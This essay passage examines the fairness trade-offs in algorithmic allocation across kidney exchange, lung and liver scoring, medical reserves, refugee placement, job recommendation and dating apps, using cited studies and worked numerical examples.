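Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose blood or tissue type is incompatible with theirs. Kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. If donor 1 is compatible with patient 2 and donor 2 with patient 1, both patients can have a transplant. Three pairs can also swap in a cycle. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at once, because a donor could otherwise back out after their own patient had received a kidney. Most exchanges therefore limit cycles to two or three pairs.

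A donor with no patient in mind can also start a chain. She gives to a stranger, whose own donor then gives to someone else, and so on. Van Basshuysen (2019), in *Philosophical and Ethical Aspects of Economic Design*, suggests that chains may encourage people to donate, because one kidney can lead to several transplants.

The usual goal in kidney exchange is to maximise the number of transplants, or their total value if some earn more points than others. This goal works against "highly sensitised" patients, whose bodies would reject most kidneys. According to *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014), these patients typically wait about three times as long as other patients on the American list for deceased donors' kidneys. They made up roughly 60% of the national exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which applies the label to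 anyone incompatible with at least 80% of donors.

Suppose pair A can join a cycle with pairs B and C, whose patients are easy to match, or a cycle with pair H, whose patient is hard to match. Nobody else in the pool suits B, C or H. To help hard-to-match patients, an exchange can count each of their transplants as 1 + g instead of 1.

| | Who gets a kidney | Transplants | Score with the extra weight |
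|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of three | A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| Cycle of two | A, H | 2 | 2 + g |

When g is above 1, the exchange picks the cycle of two, which gives two transplants instead of three. Patient A gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between a transplant for H and transplants for B and C. Setting g above 1 therefore counts H's transplant for more than B's and C's combined.

One reason to choose the cycle of two is that B and C will probably get another chance and H may not. If B and C each had a 60% chance of a kidney in the next round and H had a 10% chance, choosing the cycle of three would lead to an average of 3.1 transplants over the two rounds, and choosing the cycle of two would lead to 3.2. An exchange that maximized transplants over two rounds would therefore pick H without giving her extra weight. If B and C's chances were only 50%, the averages would be 3.1 for the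 cycle of three and 3.0 for the cycle of two. The exchange would then need a moral reason to prefer H, such as the unfairness of leaving someone to wait for years because of her antibodies.

The count can also mislead because most of the matches an exchange proposes never lead to a transplant. Someone falls ill, or a later test finds a problem. If each planned transplant has the same chance q of going ahead, and one failure cancels the whole cycle, the cycle of three produces 3q³ transplants on average and the cycle of two produces 2q². The cycle of three is better only if q is above two-thirds. In one version of their model, Dickerson and colleagues set q to 0.3, which would give 0.08 transplants for the cycle of three and 0.18 for the cycle of two.

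### The price of fairness

Economists and computer scientists call the share of the total that a fair rule gives up the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair rule) / highest possible total

In the example it is (3 − 2)/3, or one-third. Dickerson and colleagues measured it on 73 UNOS matching rounds from between October 2010 and August 2013. They used a strict rule that first matches as many highly sensitised patients as possible and only then tries to match more people overall.

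| Loss under the strict rule | Average | Worst round |
|---|---|---|
| Patients matched | 0.55 | 4 |
| Share of patients matched | 4.1% | 33.3% |
| Share of UNOS's own points | 2.8% | 19.0% |

In about half the rounds the rule did not reduce the number of transplants. The average losses are close to what theory would suggest for very large pools without chains, where Dickerson and colleagues prove a limit of 2/33, or about 6%, under certain assumptions, and about 1.5% with American blood types. But the real pools never held more than a couple of hundred pairs, and in a small pool one awkward cycle can make a big difference. When the researchers allowed for failed matches, and let some matches be much more likely to fail than others, the strict rule lost nearly all the expected transplants in a few rounds because it required including highly sensitised patients whose transplants would almost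 certainly fall through.

Giving hard-to-match patients extra weight usually loses fewer transplants than giving them strict priority, but the weight itself doesn't limit how many can be lost. Suppose the extra weight g is 4, and a donor without a patient could start a chain that reaches five easily matched patients or give her kidney to H alone. Both options score 5, so with a slightly larger g the exchange would give up four transplants out of five. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, prove that the loss can approach 100% as the weight grows. They propose putting hard-to-match patients first only while the gap between the two groups' benefits stays below a limit, and otherwise maximising the total. Policymakers set the limit, which also caps the price of fairness. Officials can then decide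 how many transplants they would give up, instead of having to choose a value of g.

Dickerson and colleagues also considered a minimum, under which an exchange must match, say, at least half of the highly sensitised patients it could possibly match. A minimum applies to the whole set of matches, which made the problem much harder for the fastest software then available. A weight was easier to handle because the exchange could build it into the data before the software ran. This is a practical reason to prefer weights, but it doesn't show that they are fairer to patients.

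The price of fairness also measures only the loss from giving these patients priority, not what they gain. In the example, it would be one-third whether H was mildly inconvenienced by waiting or about to die. Priority for these patients is easy to accept when the value is low, but a high value still has to be compared with their gain.

### Sharing organs between regions

Organs from deceased donors also raise the question of whether patients near the donor should come first. A region that keeps its own organs sometimes has to discard one because nobody local can use it. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, shows that a shared list reduces this waste but can leave regions with many donors worse off.

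For example, suppose the North uses 8 of the 10 organs its residents donate each month, and the South uses 5 of 6. With a shared list, they could use 15. The South has twice as many patients, so treating every patient alike would give the South 10 organs and the North 5, three fewer than the North uses alone. If the list instead guaranteed the North 8, the South would get 7, and both regions would do at least as well as they did alone.

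Okada recommends adjusting patients' priorities so that no region has a reason to leave. This is sensible if the North can really leave. But a patient in the South could fairly object to having a lower chance of a transplant because of her address, since the North's threat to leave doesn't show that its patients have a better claim to one.

### The American lung score

Since 2023 the United States has ranked lung patients by a sum of points that covers urgency, benefit, access and distance. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, gives the weights before and after a change in 2026 in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*:

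| Part of the score | What earns points | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A poor chance of surviving the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Outcome | A good chance of surviving five years after one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology | A blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access for children | Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Access for past donors | Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
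| Efficiency | Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

To set the original weights, OPTN first ran several rounds of an exercise that inferred weights from people's choices. According to Valapour and colleagues, the exercise gave biology a weight of 15% and access 20%, though access had a weight of 25% in the score used until 2026. The committee of lung specialists wanted more evidence on urgency, outcome and efficiency, so researchers then simulated how different weights would affect deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and hospitals.

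The 2026 change happened much faster. Federal officials had found that hospitals and organ agencies were increasingly skipping patients at the top of the list, and that the increase in skipping coincided with the new score. Giving more points to nearby patients would make lungs easier to place and, the officials hoped, get hospitals and agencies to follow the list. The lung committee had little time for modelling. It found that waiting-list deaths rose when efficiency counted for more than 15%, and that even at 15% short patients remained vulnerable.

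The whole committee was uneasy about changing the score, partly because skipping had already fallen almost to its earlier level. Nine members voted that 15% was the most responsible figure if the board felt it had to act, and three abstained. The board then approved that figure as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN's (2025) summary of the November meeting.

Five points may not sound like much, but they change the rate at which distance trades against everything else. Take two patients and suppose that each has earned the following shares of the available points:

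| | Share of distance points | Share of all other points | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer patient | 90% | 40% | 45 | 47.5 |
| Farther patient | 30% | 50% | 48 | 47 |

The farther patient used to rank first and now ranks second. Distance's weight has risen from 10% to 15%, so it counts about 59% more relative to the other factors (15/85 compared with 10/90). OPTN also replaced the scale that converts miles into points, so real scores have changed by varying amounts.

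Distance matters to patients mainly because long journeys take time and money and can make an organ harder to place. Living near a donor doesn't make anyone more deserving. Even distant patients might benefit overall if the extra weight saved lungs that would otherwise go to waste, but they would have a strong complaint if it only moved lungs from one patient to another. Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment to OPTN, argued that officials could get the efficiency in other ways, such as by holding hospitals to account when they turn down offers. The directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital pointed out that hospitals unwilling to send a team far can already filter out distant offers.

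OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights are in effect. According to a comment sent to OPTN, they took effect on 7 May 2026. They lapse after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces them. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, campaigned for the old weights before public comments closed in July. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation strongly opposed the change and saw too little evidence for either the new weights or the way the board had adopted them (ISHLT, 2026).

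The opponents can point to improved outcomes. In a study described by Respiratory Therapy, 11.2% of patients died or left the waiting list without a transplant before lungs began to travel farther in 2017, and 8.4% did so afterward. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the 2023 score. Comparisons over time can't separate the score's effect from other improvements in medicine, but they give little reason to think that the old weights were failing patients.

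### The British liver score

In 2018 the United Kingdom began offering many donated livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much life each patient would gain. This seems like an ideal objective, since it combines urgency and outcome in one unit and needs no weights:

score = expected life with a transplant − expected life without one

The difficulty was that both terms counted only the next five years. In the following example, all the survival times are certain.

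| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Years of life without one | 3 | 1 |
| Years gained | 27 | 11 |
| Years gained within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. The five-year limit kept the younger patient's main advantage, her long life after a transplant, out of the score, but her better short-term prospects without one still counted against her. Because most people who receive a liver survive at least five years, predicted survival with a transplant varied little between patients, and the score depended mostly on predicted survival without one. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues traced younger patients' disadvantage to this limit in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024).

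Attia and colleagues (2024) used records from the Edinburgh transplant unit to study how age affects a patient's priority for a liver, in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. The allocation score tended to favour patients aged 60 and over above those aged 25 to 49 with similarly severe disease. Transplants had shifted from younger to older patients since the score was introduced, though fewer people were dying on the waiting list in the short term.

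One defense of the score is that a patient with one year left to live should get a liver before a patient with three. This is persuasive if a younger patient who has to wait still gets a liver in time, but much less so if she has to become desperately ill first. But this defense is based on urgency, and officials had described the goal as benefit.

Looking a little further ahead might not help. With a ten-year limit, the younger patient in the table would score 7 and the older one 9. The younger patient would score higher only if the limit were more than 14 years. Predictions that far ahead depend on how patients fared after operations many years ago, when treatment was different. Removing the limit would also put older people at a severe disadvantage, because they have fewer years to gain. Some would accept this on the grounds that the old have already had more life than the young. Others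 think that a person's claim to treatment shouldn't shrink with age. Choosing a time limit therefore involves a moral judgement about age as well as a statistical one about how far ahead anyone can predict.

The American lung score also measures outcomes over five years, but there the limit can have the opposite effect. The Tampa doctors complain that the score disadvantages older patients. They put median survival after a transplant for one common lung disease at about 4.9 years, so five years is long enough to separate lung patients with good and bad prospects, which it is too short to do for most liver patients.

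### Reserves for ventilators and vaccines

Adding points works badly when officials want each of several groups to get part of the supply. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators for twelve sick health workers and twenty other patients. Each health worker scores 6 for expected benefit and everyone else scores 7. If health workers get a bonus of less than 1 point, none of them gets a ventilator, but if the bonus is more than 1 point, they get all ten. Real patients' scores vary more, so the change would be less sudden, but the result would still depend on who was ill that week. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, planners in Minnesota had worried that giving key workers priority could use up nearly all the ventilators.

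Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez (2024), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, propose dividing the supply into categories, each with its own order of priority. The hospital could reserve three ventilators for health workers and give the other seven to the patients most likely to benefit. It then doesn't have to decide how many points of expected benefit a health worker's job is worth. The proposal has three basic requirements: patients may receive units only from categories they are eligible for, no unit may go unused while an eligible patient goes without, and each category must follow its own order of priority.

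These requirements don't settle whether the hospital should allocate the reserved or the open ventilators first, and the order can change who gets one. Suppose three of the ten patients with the best prospects are health workers, and two of those are in the top seven. If the hospital allocates the reserved ventilators first, these three workers get them and the other seven patients get the rest, just as they would with no reserve. If it allocates the open ventilators first, two workers get those and three more get the reserved ones, for a total of five. A reserve of three can therefore mean that at least three workers get ventilators, or that three get them in addition to any who get open ones.

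Reserves became common for vaccines during the pandemic. In March 2021, California set aside 40% of its doses for its most disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Setting the size of a reserve is a value judgement, just as setting a weight is, but the public can understand and dispute a figure like 40% more easily than a bonus in a formula. Reserves are less useful for comparing individual patients, since someone still has to rank the people within each category.

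### Placing refugees where they will find work

Officials have often placed refugees wherever there was room. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak and colleagues (2018) suggested using records of earlier arrivals to predict how likely each newcomer is to find work in each location. For a family, they used the chance that at least one member would find a job. An algorithm then assigns refugees to locations to maximize expected employment within each location's capacity.

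Take two families and two cities with room for one family each:

| Chance of finding work | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Family 2 | 50% | 20% |

Both families would do better in City A. The algorithm sends Family 2 there and Family 1 to City B, because this gives an average of 1.0 families in work, compared with 0.8 if the placements were swapped. Family 1's chance of work is 10 percentage points lower so that Family 2's can be 30 points higher.

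When Bansak and colleagues applied the method to past arrivals, predicted employment rose from about 34% to 48% in the United States and from about 15% to 26% in Switzerland. HIAS, an American resettlement agency, adopted similar software called Annie MOORE in 2018 and let its staff adjust the recommendations. In *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, Ahani and colleagues (2021) estimated from earlier cases that the software could raise employment by 22% to 38%. These figures are all predictions about what would have happened to people who went elsewhere. A stronger test would be to place some refugees by algorithm and others in the usual way, then compare how they fared.

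Early employment is also only a proxy for a good life in a new country. The American data recorded whether refugees had work about 90 days after arrival. A system that maximizes employment at that point may send a trained nurse to a town with plenty of warehouse jobs, when two years later she would be doing better in a city where she could requalify. The Swiss data covered employment in the third year, which reduces this problem.

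### Counting refugees' own preferences

Now suppose Family 1 has relatives in City A and Family 2 has relatives in City B. Both want to swap, although that would lower the expected number of families in work from 1.0 to 0.8. An official who refuses must explain why the extra employment matters more than what both families want. The families may know things that aren't in the records, such as that a cousin can offer a job or look after the children. They can also move after they arrive, and the prediction for the city they left would then no longer apply.

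Van Basshuysen describes something similar in the European Union's 2015 scheme to move asylum seekers from the countries where they first arrived. The scheme let receiving countries state preferences but did not systematically consider the refugees' preferences. Many refugees disappeared when they learned where they were going, or moved on illegally afterwards.

A placement agency can take both employment and refugees' preferences into account. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2022) proposes a method that lets officials set a minimum for average employment and then satisfies refugees' preferences as far as that minimum allows. The two families could swap under a minimum of 0.8 but not 0.9. To set the minimum, officials would at least have to state how much employment they would give up for the sake of family ties.

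A placement system should sometimes override preferences. Van Basshuysen imagines three refugees and two countries, X with two places and Y with one. Refugees 1 and 2 would accept either country but prefer Y. Refugee 3 can accept only Y, because X persecutes people of her religion. Y ranks Refugee 2 first, Refugee 1 second and Refugee 3 last.

| | Refugee 1 | Refugee 2 | Refugee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
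| Stable matching | X | Y | No place |
| Most people placed | X | X | Y |

The stable matching respects the preferences of Y and Refugee 2, but it leaves Refugee 3 without protection while a place in X goes unfilled. Van Basshuysen would place all three, because Refugee 3 is the worst off and places are scarce. That seems right, since Refugee 2 loses only her preferred country. If every country respected refugees' rights, officials could reasonably ask each refugee to accept any country, and a stable matching would then fill as many places as possible.

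### Preferences of receiving countries

Van Basshuysen also argues that receiving countries' preferences should often not count at all. The European scheme let countries state preferences so that refugees would settle in more easily, but according to the European Commission, most countries used them to exclude people. Some were reluctant to take unaccompanied children, disabled people and others whom the scheme was meant to prioritize.

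Banning preferences about ethnicity would solve only part of the problem, because a country could ask for speakers of a particular language and get much the same result. Using countries' preferences can also be unfair to other countries. If a hundred refugees all prefer one country to another, the preferred country takes whomever it likes and the other gets the rest, regardless of its own preferences. A government that wanted fewer refugees would even have a reason to treat them badly, so that others would refuse to come.

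He therefore suggests treating countries as Boston treats its schools. Refugees would rank the countries, and each country would have priorities drawn from a list that all the countries had agreed on, such as vulnerability, family already living there or knowledge of the language. Deferred acceptance would then assign refugees to countries, so they could rank the countries honestly.

This is a clear improvement on letting governments choose people, but language is still on the list of priorities. A country that wanted to keep out an ethnic group could give priority to speakers of a language that few members of that group know. The body that approves the priorities would have to consider whom each one excludes in practice as well as how neutral it sounds.

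Governments can also refuse to take part. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the European scheme in court and lost, and Hungary's prime minister said his country still wouldn't join. By July 2017, almost two years after the scheme began, it had moved fewer than 25,000 of the planned 160,000 people. Letting governments have their preferences could be justified where a country would otherwise take nobody, since a biased scheme that places many refugees may do more good than a fair one that places few. But the countries in the European scheme had been allowed to state preferences, and most of the places still went unfilled.

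## Recommending jobs and partners when people compete for the same match

A resettlement agency decides which family gets a place, while a job site or dating app can usually only make suggestions, but both deal with scarcity. A million people can watch the same video, but a vacancy goes to one applicant, and a possible partner also has to choose the user. A system that picks the best suggestions for each person without considering what it suggests to others can therefore direct many people to the same few jobs or partners, and the resulting loss is called congestion.

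### Two applicants and two jobs

Suppose two applicants each value job A at 0.9 and job B at 0.6. Each job has one vacancy, and each applicant has time for one application. A site that ranks jobs separately for each person puts A first for both. If both apply to A, only one gets it and nobody fills B, so the total value is 0.9. If the site sends one applicant to each job, the total is 1.5.

The applicant sent to B gets her second choice and may never learn that the site steered someone else to A. But she has less reason to complain than it seems, because B is worth 0.6 to her and an even chance of getting A would have been worth 0.45. She would still do best to apply for B if the site told her everything.

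That changes if B is worth only 0.4 to each of them. Coordination still gives a higher total, 1.3, but she would now do better to compete for A. The plan works only if she doesn't know what the site is doing, or knows and agrees to it. If the site doesn't tell her, it is using her ignorance to benefit the other applicant. A reasonable test of a coordinated recommendation is whether the person would still follow it if she knew how the site had chosen it. If she wouldn't, the site should at least disclose that it spreads applicants across vacancies, and let her search the full list.

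When the applicants are alike, a coin toss is a fair way to decide who goes where. Before the toss, each expects 0.75 if B is worth 0.6, and 0.65 if it is worth 0.4. Both are more than the 0.45 they would expect without coordination, so both applicants have reason to agree to the toss in advance, even if the loser later regrets it.

If the applicants differ slightly, say because one values B at 0.65, a site that maximises the total always sends her to B. Adaptable people would keep getting their second choices, and would learn to hide how adaptable they are. Tossing a coin instead would lower the average total by only 0.025, which seems a small loss for treating the applicants equally.

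If the site settles both placements with one coin toss, it always fills both jobs. If it tosses separately for each applicant, it sends them to the same job half the time, and the average total drops from 1.5 to about 1.13. In a large market, separate tosses roughly balance out.

*ReCon* (2023) reduces congestion in job recommendations with optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. It chooses the shares f that minimise

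Σ f(u, i) × d(u, i)

where f(u, i) is how much of job seeker u's recommendations go to job i, and d(u, i) is the cost of matching them, which is high for a poor match. Limits on how much each job can receive stop everyone from going to the same one. With two identical applicants, both ways of splitting them cost the same, so the formula can't say who should get A.

### A job she likes or a job she can get

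The example treats the value of a job as one number, but a job site has to consider both how much the applicant would like the job and how likely she is to get it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the French public employment service, compared the two. One score measured how well a vacancy fitted the job seeker's stated criteria, such as occupation, location and pay. The other, from a model trained on past hires, estimated the job seeker's chance of being hired. On average, the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th on stated criteria, and the vacancy that best fitted those criteria ranked 4,403rd on the hiring score.

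Their model combines the two. The value of showing someone a vacancy is

p × σ × ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

where p is the chance that an application succeeds. Δ is how far the job's appeal exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile, and this minimum rises as p falls, because applying takes effort and rejection hurts. σ measures how much people's tastes vary in ways the system can't see. Here are three invented vacancies, with σ set to 1:

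| | Chance of success | Δ | Chance she applies | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 5% | 1 | 73% | 0.066 |
| Decent job | 20% | 0 | 50% | 0.139 |
| Easy job to get | 30% | −2 | 12% | 0.038 |

A system that predicts applications would show her the dream job first, and one that predicts success would show her the easy job. But the decent job is worth more than the other two together. An application reveals only that she thought it was worth applying, not how much she stood to gain.

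Bied and colleagues ran two trials, in 2022 and 2023, in which about 50,000 job seekers each received ten recommendations from a randomly chosen algorithm. In the first trial, a half-and-half mixture of the two rankings got about 15% more clicks than ranking by stated criteria alone. In the second, two newer algorithms roughly doubled the application rate. One predicted applications, and the other predicted hires using information about applications and preferences. By the model's own measure of welfare, the algorithm that predicted hires came close to the best possible ranking but was only modestly better than the one that predicted applications, so predicting applications was a decent proxy in this setting. Hires were too rare to confirm this directly, at around 0.4 per thousand recommendations in the group whose recommendations used stated criteria alone.

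Bied and colleagues deliberately left out congestion, ranking vacancies for each person as if nobody else were looking for a job. Their best algorithm is therefore the best for one job seeker, and might do worse if a whole country used it.

### What happened when employment services tried it

The Swedish employment service tested a recommender system on Platsbanken, the country's largest job board. The system was built around applicants' tastes and recommended vacancies that people with similar click histories had viewed. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, randomised both the 1.9 million users and the 605,000 vacancies, so that only some users saw recommendations and only some vacancies could appear in them.

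Among users whose employment records the researchers could see, those shown recommendations had about 0.65% higher employment. Recommending a particular vacancy raised a user's chance of working there by 10%, although an undated abstract by Le Barbanchon and colleagues reports 5%. Congestion was small. People who saw no recommendations were 1.5% less likely to get jobs at workplaces the site recommended to others than at workplaces it didn't recommend, despite applying to both at similar rates. But firms with more recommended vacancies didn't hire significantly more people, so it is hard to tell how much the system created jobs and how much it changed who got them.

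Congestion may have been limited partly because the system excluded any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the previous month, roughly the most popular 15%. The site labelled the results "Suggestions for you", so users couldn't tell from the label that popular jobs had been excluded. A user whose ideal job was among them could still find it by searching.

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes a French experiment designed to maximise total hires. It covered 800,000 job seekers in late 2019, two-thirds of whom received emails recommending firms that were likely to hire. A model of each local labour market favoured firms with many expected hires, penalised recommendations far from a person's occupation, and treated each extra application to a firm as doing less good than the last. The model produced a probability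 for every pairing of a person and a firm, and the researchers used those probabilities to draw the recommendations at random.

The emails had no significant effect on the overall chance of finding a job within four months. Hiring on short-term contracts rose by about 1%, but this result was only marginally significant. The problem was mostly that few people acted on the advice. The emails raised the rate of applying to a recommended firm by about one percentage point, to 7.3%. The advice itself was good, since about one application in 143 to the recommended firms succeeded, compared with one in 386 across all the firms on the platform.

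Behaghel and colleagues also tested congestion by recommending some firms to about 41 people each and others to about 85. Applications to the more widely recommended firms succeeded 13% less often. That drop is surprisingly large, because the extra recommendations increased applications to those firms by only about 4%. The estimate is also imprecise, so the result supports the idea that crowding matters but doesn't establish how much.

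The emails said that the firms "might be interested in your profile". They didn't mention that the service was spreading people out or that chance had helped pick the firms. Some recipients got recommendations in a neighbouring occupation, which the email described as suiting a profile close to theirs. Applications there succeeded about a third less often than applications in people's own occupations. This doesn't prove that the advice harmed them, since the model redirected people with poor prospects in their own occupations. But they were the ones being asked to try something else to raise the total, and the emails could easily have explained this in a sentence.

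The best evidence that congestion can cancel the benefits of good advice comes from Denmark. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) studied about 92,000 unemployed people. They gave some of them information about vacancies in their chosen occupations, suggestions of other suitable occupations, or both, and varied the share of people advised from region to region. Where fewer than half got advice, either kind alone raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters got advice, recipients did about as well as people who got none. Those without advice weren't worse off and may even have gained, because the advised job seekers were crowding into the same occupations as each other.

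A trial that advised only a tenth of job seekers could therefore have looked successful and led to a national programme that achieved nothing. The Swedish system may have avoided this because it gave each person a different list of specific vacancies, while the Danish one gave similar people similar advice. No experiment has compared the two approaches directly.

Altmann and colleagues suggest keeping such programmes limited and giving each kind of advice to those who gain most from it. Suggesting other occupations mainly helped people whose own occupations had poor prospects. This approach is sensible, but it makes advice scarce, so somebody has to decide who gets it. Coordinating the advice would let everyone get some, though not everyone could get the best tip.

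In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) tested another objective in a trial with over 1,250 people. Recommendations based on assessed skills and those based on past jobs both tended to help people find work. The skill-based ones did particularly well for people with little experience, to whom a system that learns only from a person's history has less to offer.

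### When the other person also has to choose

The people a dating app recommends to a user also receive recommendations themselves. Reciprocal recommendation suggests people based on how likely both sides are to be interested. Suppose Maya has an 80% chance of liking Ben, but he has a 10% chance of liking her. She and Carl each have a 50% chance of liking the other. A ranking based only on Maya's taste puts Ben first. If these probabilities are independent, the chance of mutual interest is 8% with Ben and 25% with Carl, so a reciprocal ranking puts Carl first.

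People also have to notice each other. Tomita and Yokoyama (2024), in *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets*, multiply the two chances of interest by the chance that each person looks far enough down their list to see the other:

chance of a match = p₁ × p₂ × v(k) × v(l)

Here v(k) is the chance that someone looks at the profile in position k. If people look at the second profile half the time, and Maya and Carl are each second on the other's list, their 25% chance drops to about 6%.

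The obvious objective is the expected number of matches. Tomita and Yokoyama argue that maximizing it can treat people unfairly, and they borrow a test from the theory of fair division. They define a person's opportunity as that person's positions in everyone else's recommendation lists. One person envies another on the same side of the market if they would expect more matches with the other's positions than with their own. Recommendations are "double envy-free" if nobody on either side envies anyone on their own side.

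*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) illustrates the conflict with one person on one side and two on the other. Suppose Nina always looks at the first profile and has a 50% chance of looking at the second. If she sees Omar, they are certain to match, and if she sees Paul, they have a 90% chance of matching.

| | Omar's expected matches | Paul's expected matches | Total |
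|---|---|---|---|
| Omar always first | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Each first half the time | 0.75 | 0.675 | 1.425 |

Paul envies Omar in the first row because he would expect 0.9 matches in Omar's position. Taking turns removes the envy and reduces the number of matches by less than 2%. This is much like sharing exposure between two nearly equal videos, except that Omar and Paul are themselves looking for partners.

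Tomita and Yokoyama address this by maximising the product of people's expected matches (the Nash rule described earlier), alternating between the two sides. In their experiments on artificial and real data, this method nearly eliminated envy and kept the number of matches competitive with that of existing methods.

This rule can make recommendations much less useful, as equal exposure can when job applicants differ greatly in relevance. It always gives Omar and Paul equal turns, however unlikely Nina is to want Paul. If Paul's chance of matching with her were 10% instead of 90%, taking turns would cut her expected matches by about 21%.

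### Whether a dating app wants its users to succeed

A dating app that charges a monthly fee loses two customers when it introduces two people who stay together. Match Group, which owns several dating apps, argues that its interests still align with those of users looking for a lasting relationship, according to Michigan Public (2024). Couples who meet on an app may recommend it to their single friends.

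Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, models when this alignment would fail. In her model, a monopoly platform knows how desirable each user is and chooses whom they meet, while users pay or watch advertisements for as long as they search. Pairing people of equal desirability produces the most welfare, but the platform can sometimes earn more by also showing users people they will reject.

As a simplified example, suppose a user values a good match at $400 and a poor one at $200, and the app charges $40 a month, the most she will pay. If the app finds her a good match at once, it earns $40. If it has only a 50% chance of showing her a good match each month, she will search for two months on average and pay $80. She will still turn down poor matches, because continuing to search is worth $400 − $80 = $320, more than the $200 she would get from a poor match. The delay moves $40 from her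 to the app and also wastes the time of the people she rejects.

The app would have no reason to delay her match if it could charge her $400 for an immediate introduction. Gieselmann finds that delay is profitable when a platform can't charge high fees tailored to each user, or when it earns money from advertising. Charging by the month is also more attractive when users are overconfident, because they expect to find someone soon and underestimate what they will spend. Better data can make the problem worse by helping a platform identify good matches and withhold them.

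This establishes a motive but doesn't show that any particular app acts on it. Researchers writing for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, also found contradictory incentives, but said they weren't claiming that matchmaking firms deliberately provide substandard technology, because such firms wouldn't survive long without satisfying customers. *Love Behind the Paywall*, by the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, alleges that apps hide better matches to keep people paying. Apps do depend heavily on subscriptions and paid extras, but so would an honest app. Showing deliberate mismatching would require evidence that an app had a better match available and held it back for revenue.

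Michigan Public describes a hypothetical app that gets paid only when a couple match and leave. This would remove the app's reason to delay matches, but couples could avoid the fee by claiming the match had failed. The app would earn most from people who are easy to match, so it might neglect everyone else. It would also need to define success, since a couple who leave together may break up and return a few months later.

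### Which preferences deserve to be served

Tomita and Yokoyama take each person's chance of liking another as given. If Nina would never consider Paul because of his race, his chance of matching with her is zero wherever he is ranked, so by their definition he has no reason to envy Omar. By the same definition, a man whom everyone on the app rejects for his race envies nobody. The test can therefore detect unfairness in the ranking but not in the preferences it is based on.

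A dating app can cater to racial preferences by offering a filter that hides everyone of a given race. It can also learn these preferences from users' behaviour without anyone asking it to.

The case for serving racial preferences in dating rests on people's freedom to choose their partners. Nobody owes anyone a date, and few choices matter more to a person's life. We don't ask people to justify being attracted to one sex, or to someone's voice. An app that pushed users towards people they didn't want, in order to improve their attitudes, would be interfering in a choice it has little right to influence. It might not help the people being rejected either, since showing them to more users who will reject them for their race exposes them to more rejections and perhaps some abuse. And members of a minority may use a racial filter to find each other, often because they want a partner who shares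 their experience.

The case against rests on the combined effect of many people making the same choice. Suppose 1,000 women use an app, and a man would normally have a 5% chance of mutual interest with each, or 50 possible matches. If half of them filter out his race, he has 25. If the other half are also slightly less likely to match with him, at 4% instead of 5%, he has 20. But an app that sorts by predicted interest will put him below every otherwise similar man, and if few women scroll that far, he may get almost none. No single woman caused this or could fix it, and each may be within her rights, but a whole group of people can still be shut out of one of the main ways to meet a partner.

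I think both arguments are sound, but they mostly apply to different parties. Intimate freedom protects a person's right to refuse a partner. It doesn't oblige a company to build a tool for rejecting a whole race in advance, or to organise its catalogue by race. It gives even less support to bias that a system learns from other users. A system that recommends what similar users liked may hide Black men from a woman with no racial preference, because other women of her age and neighbourhood tend to pass them over. Her freedom doesn't justify that ranking, because it reflects their preferences rather than hers.

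So an app should respect each user's refusals without turning them into predictions about other people. Deleting race from the data won't achieve this on its own, because names, photographs and neighbourhoods reveal much of the same information. The app would have to check whether people with similar profiles get similar chances of being seen. It is harder to decide how to handle filters that minorities use to find each other. Letting people search by language, religion or shared interests instead would preserve some of the benefit, but people could also use those filters to exclude others.

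Hiring is ethically easier than dating in one respect, because employers don't have the same claim to choose freely as people choosing a partner, and many countries forbid racial discrimination at work. But a job site that tries to help applicants can still pass on employers' discrimination. The French model that Bied and colleagues started from was trained on past hires, and its inputs included age, sex and whether a job seeker had children. If some employers had avoided hiring mothers, such a model could predict that mothers had a poor chance there and recommend other firms to them.

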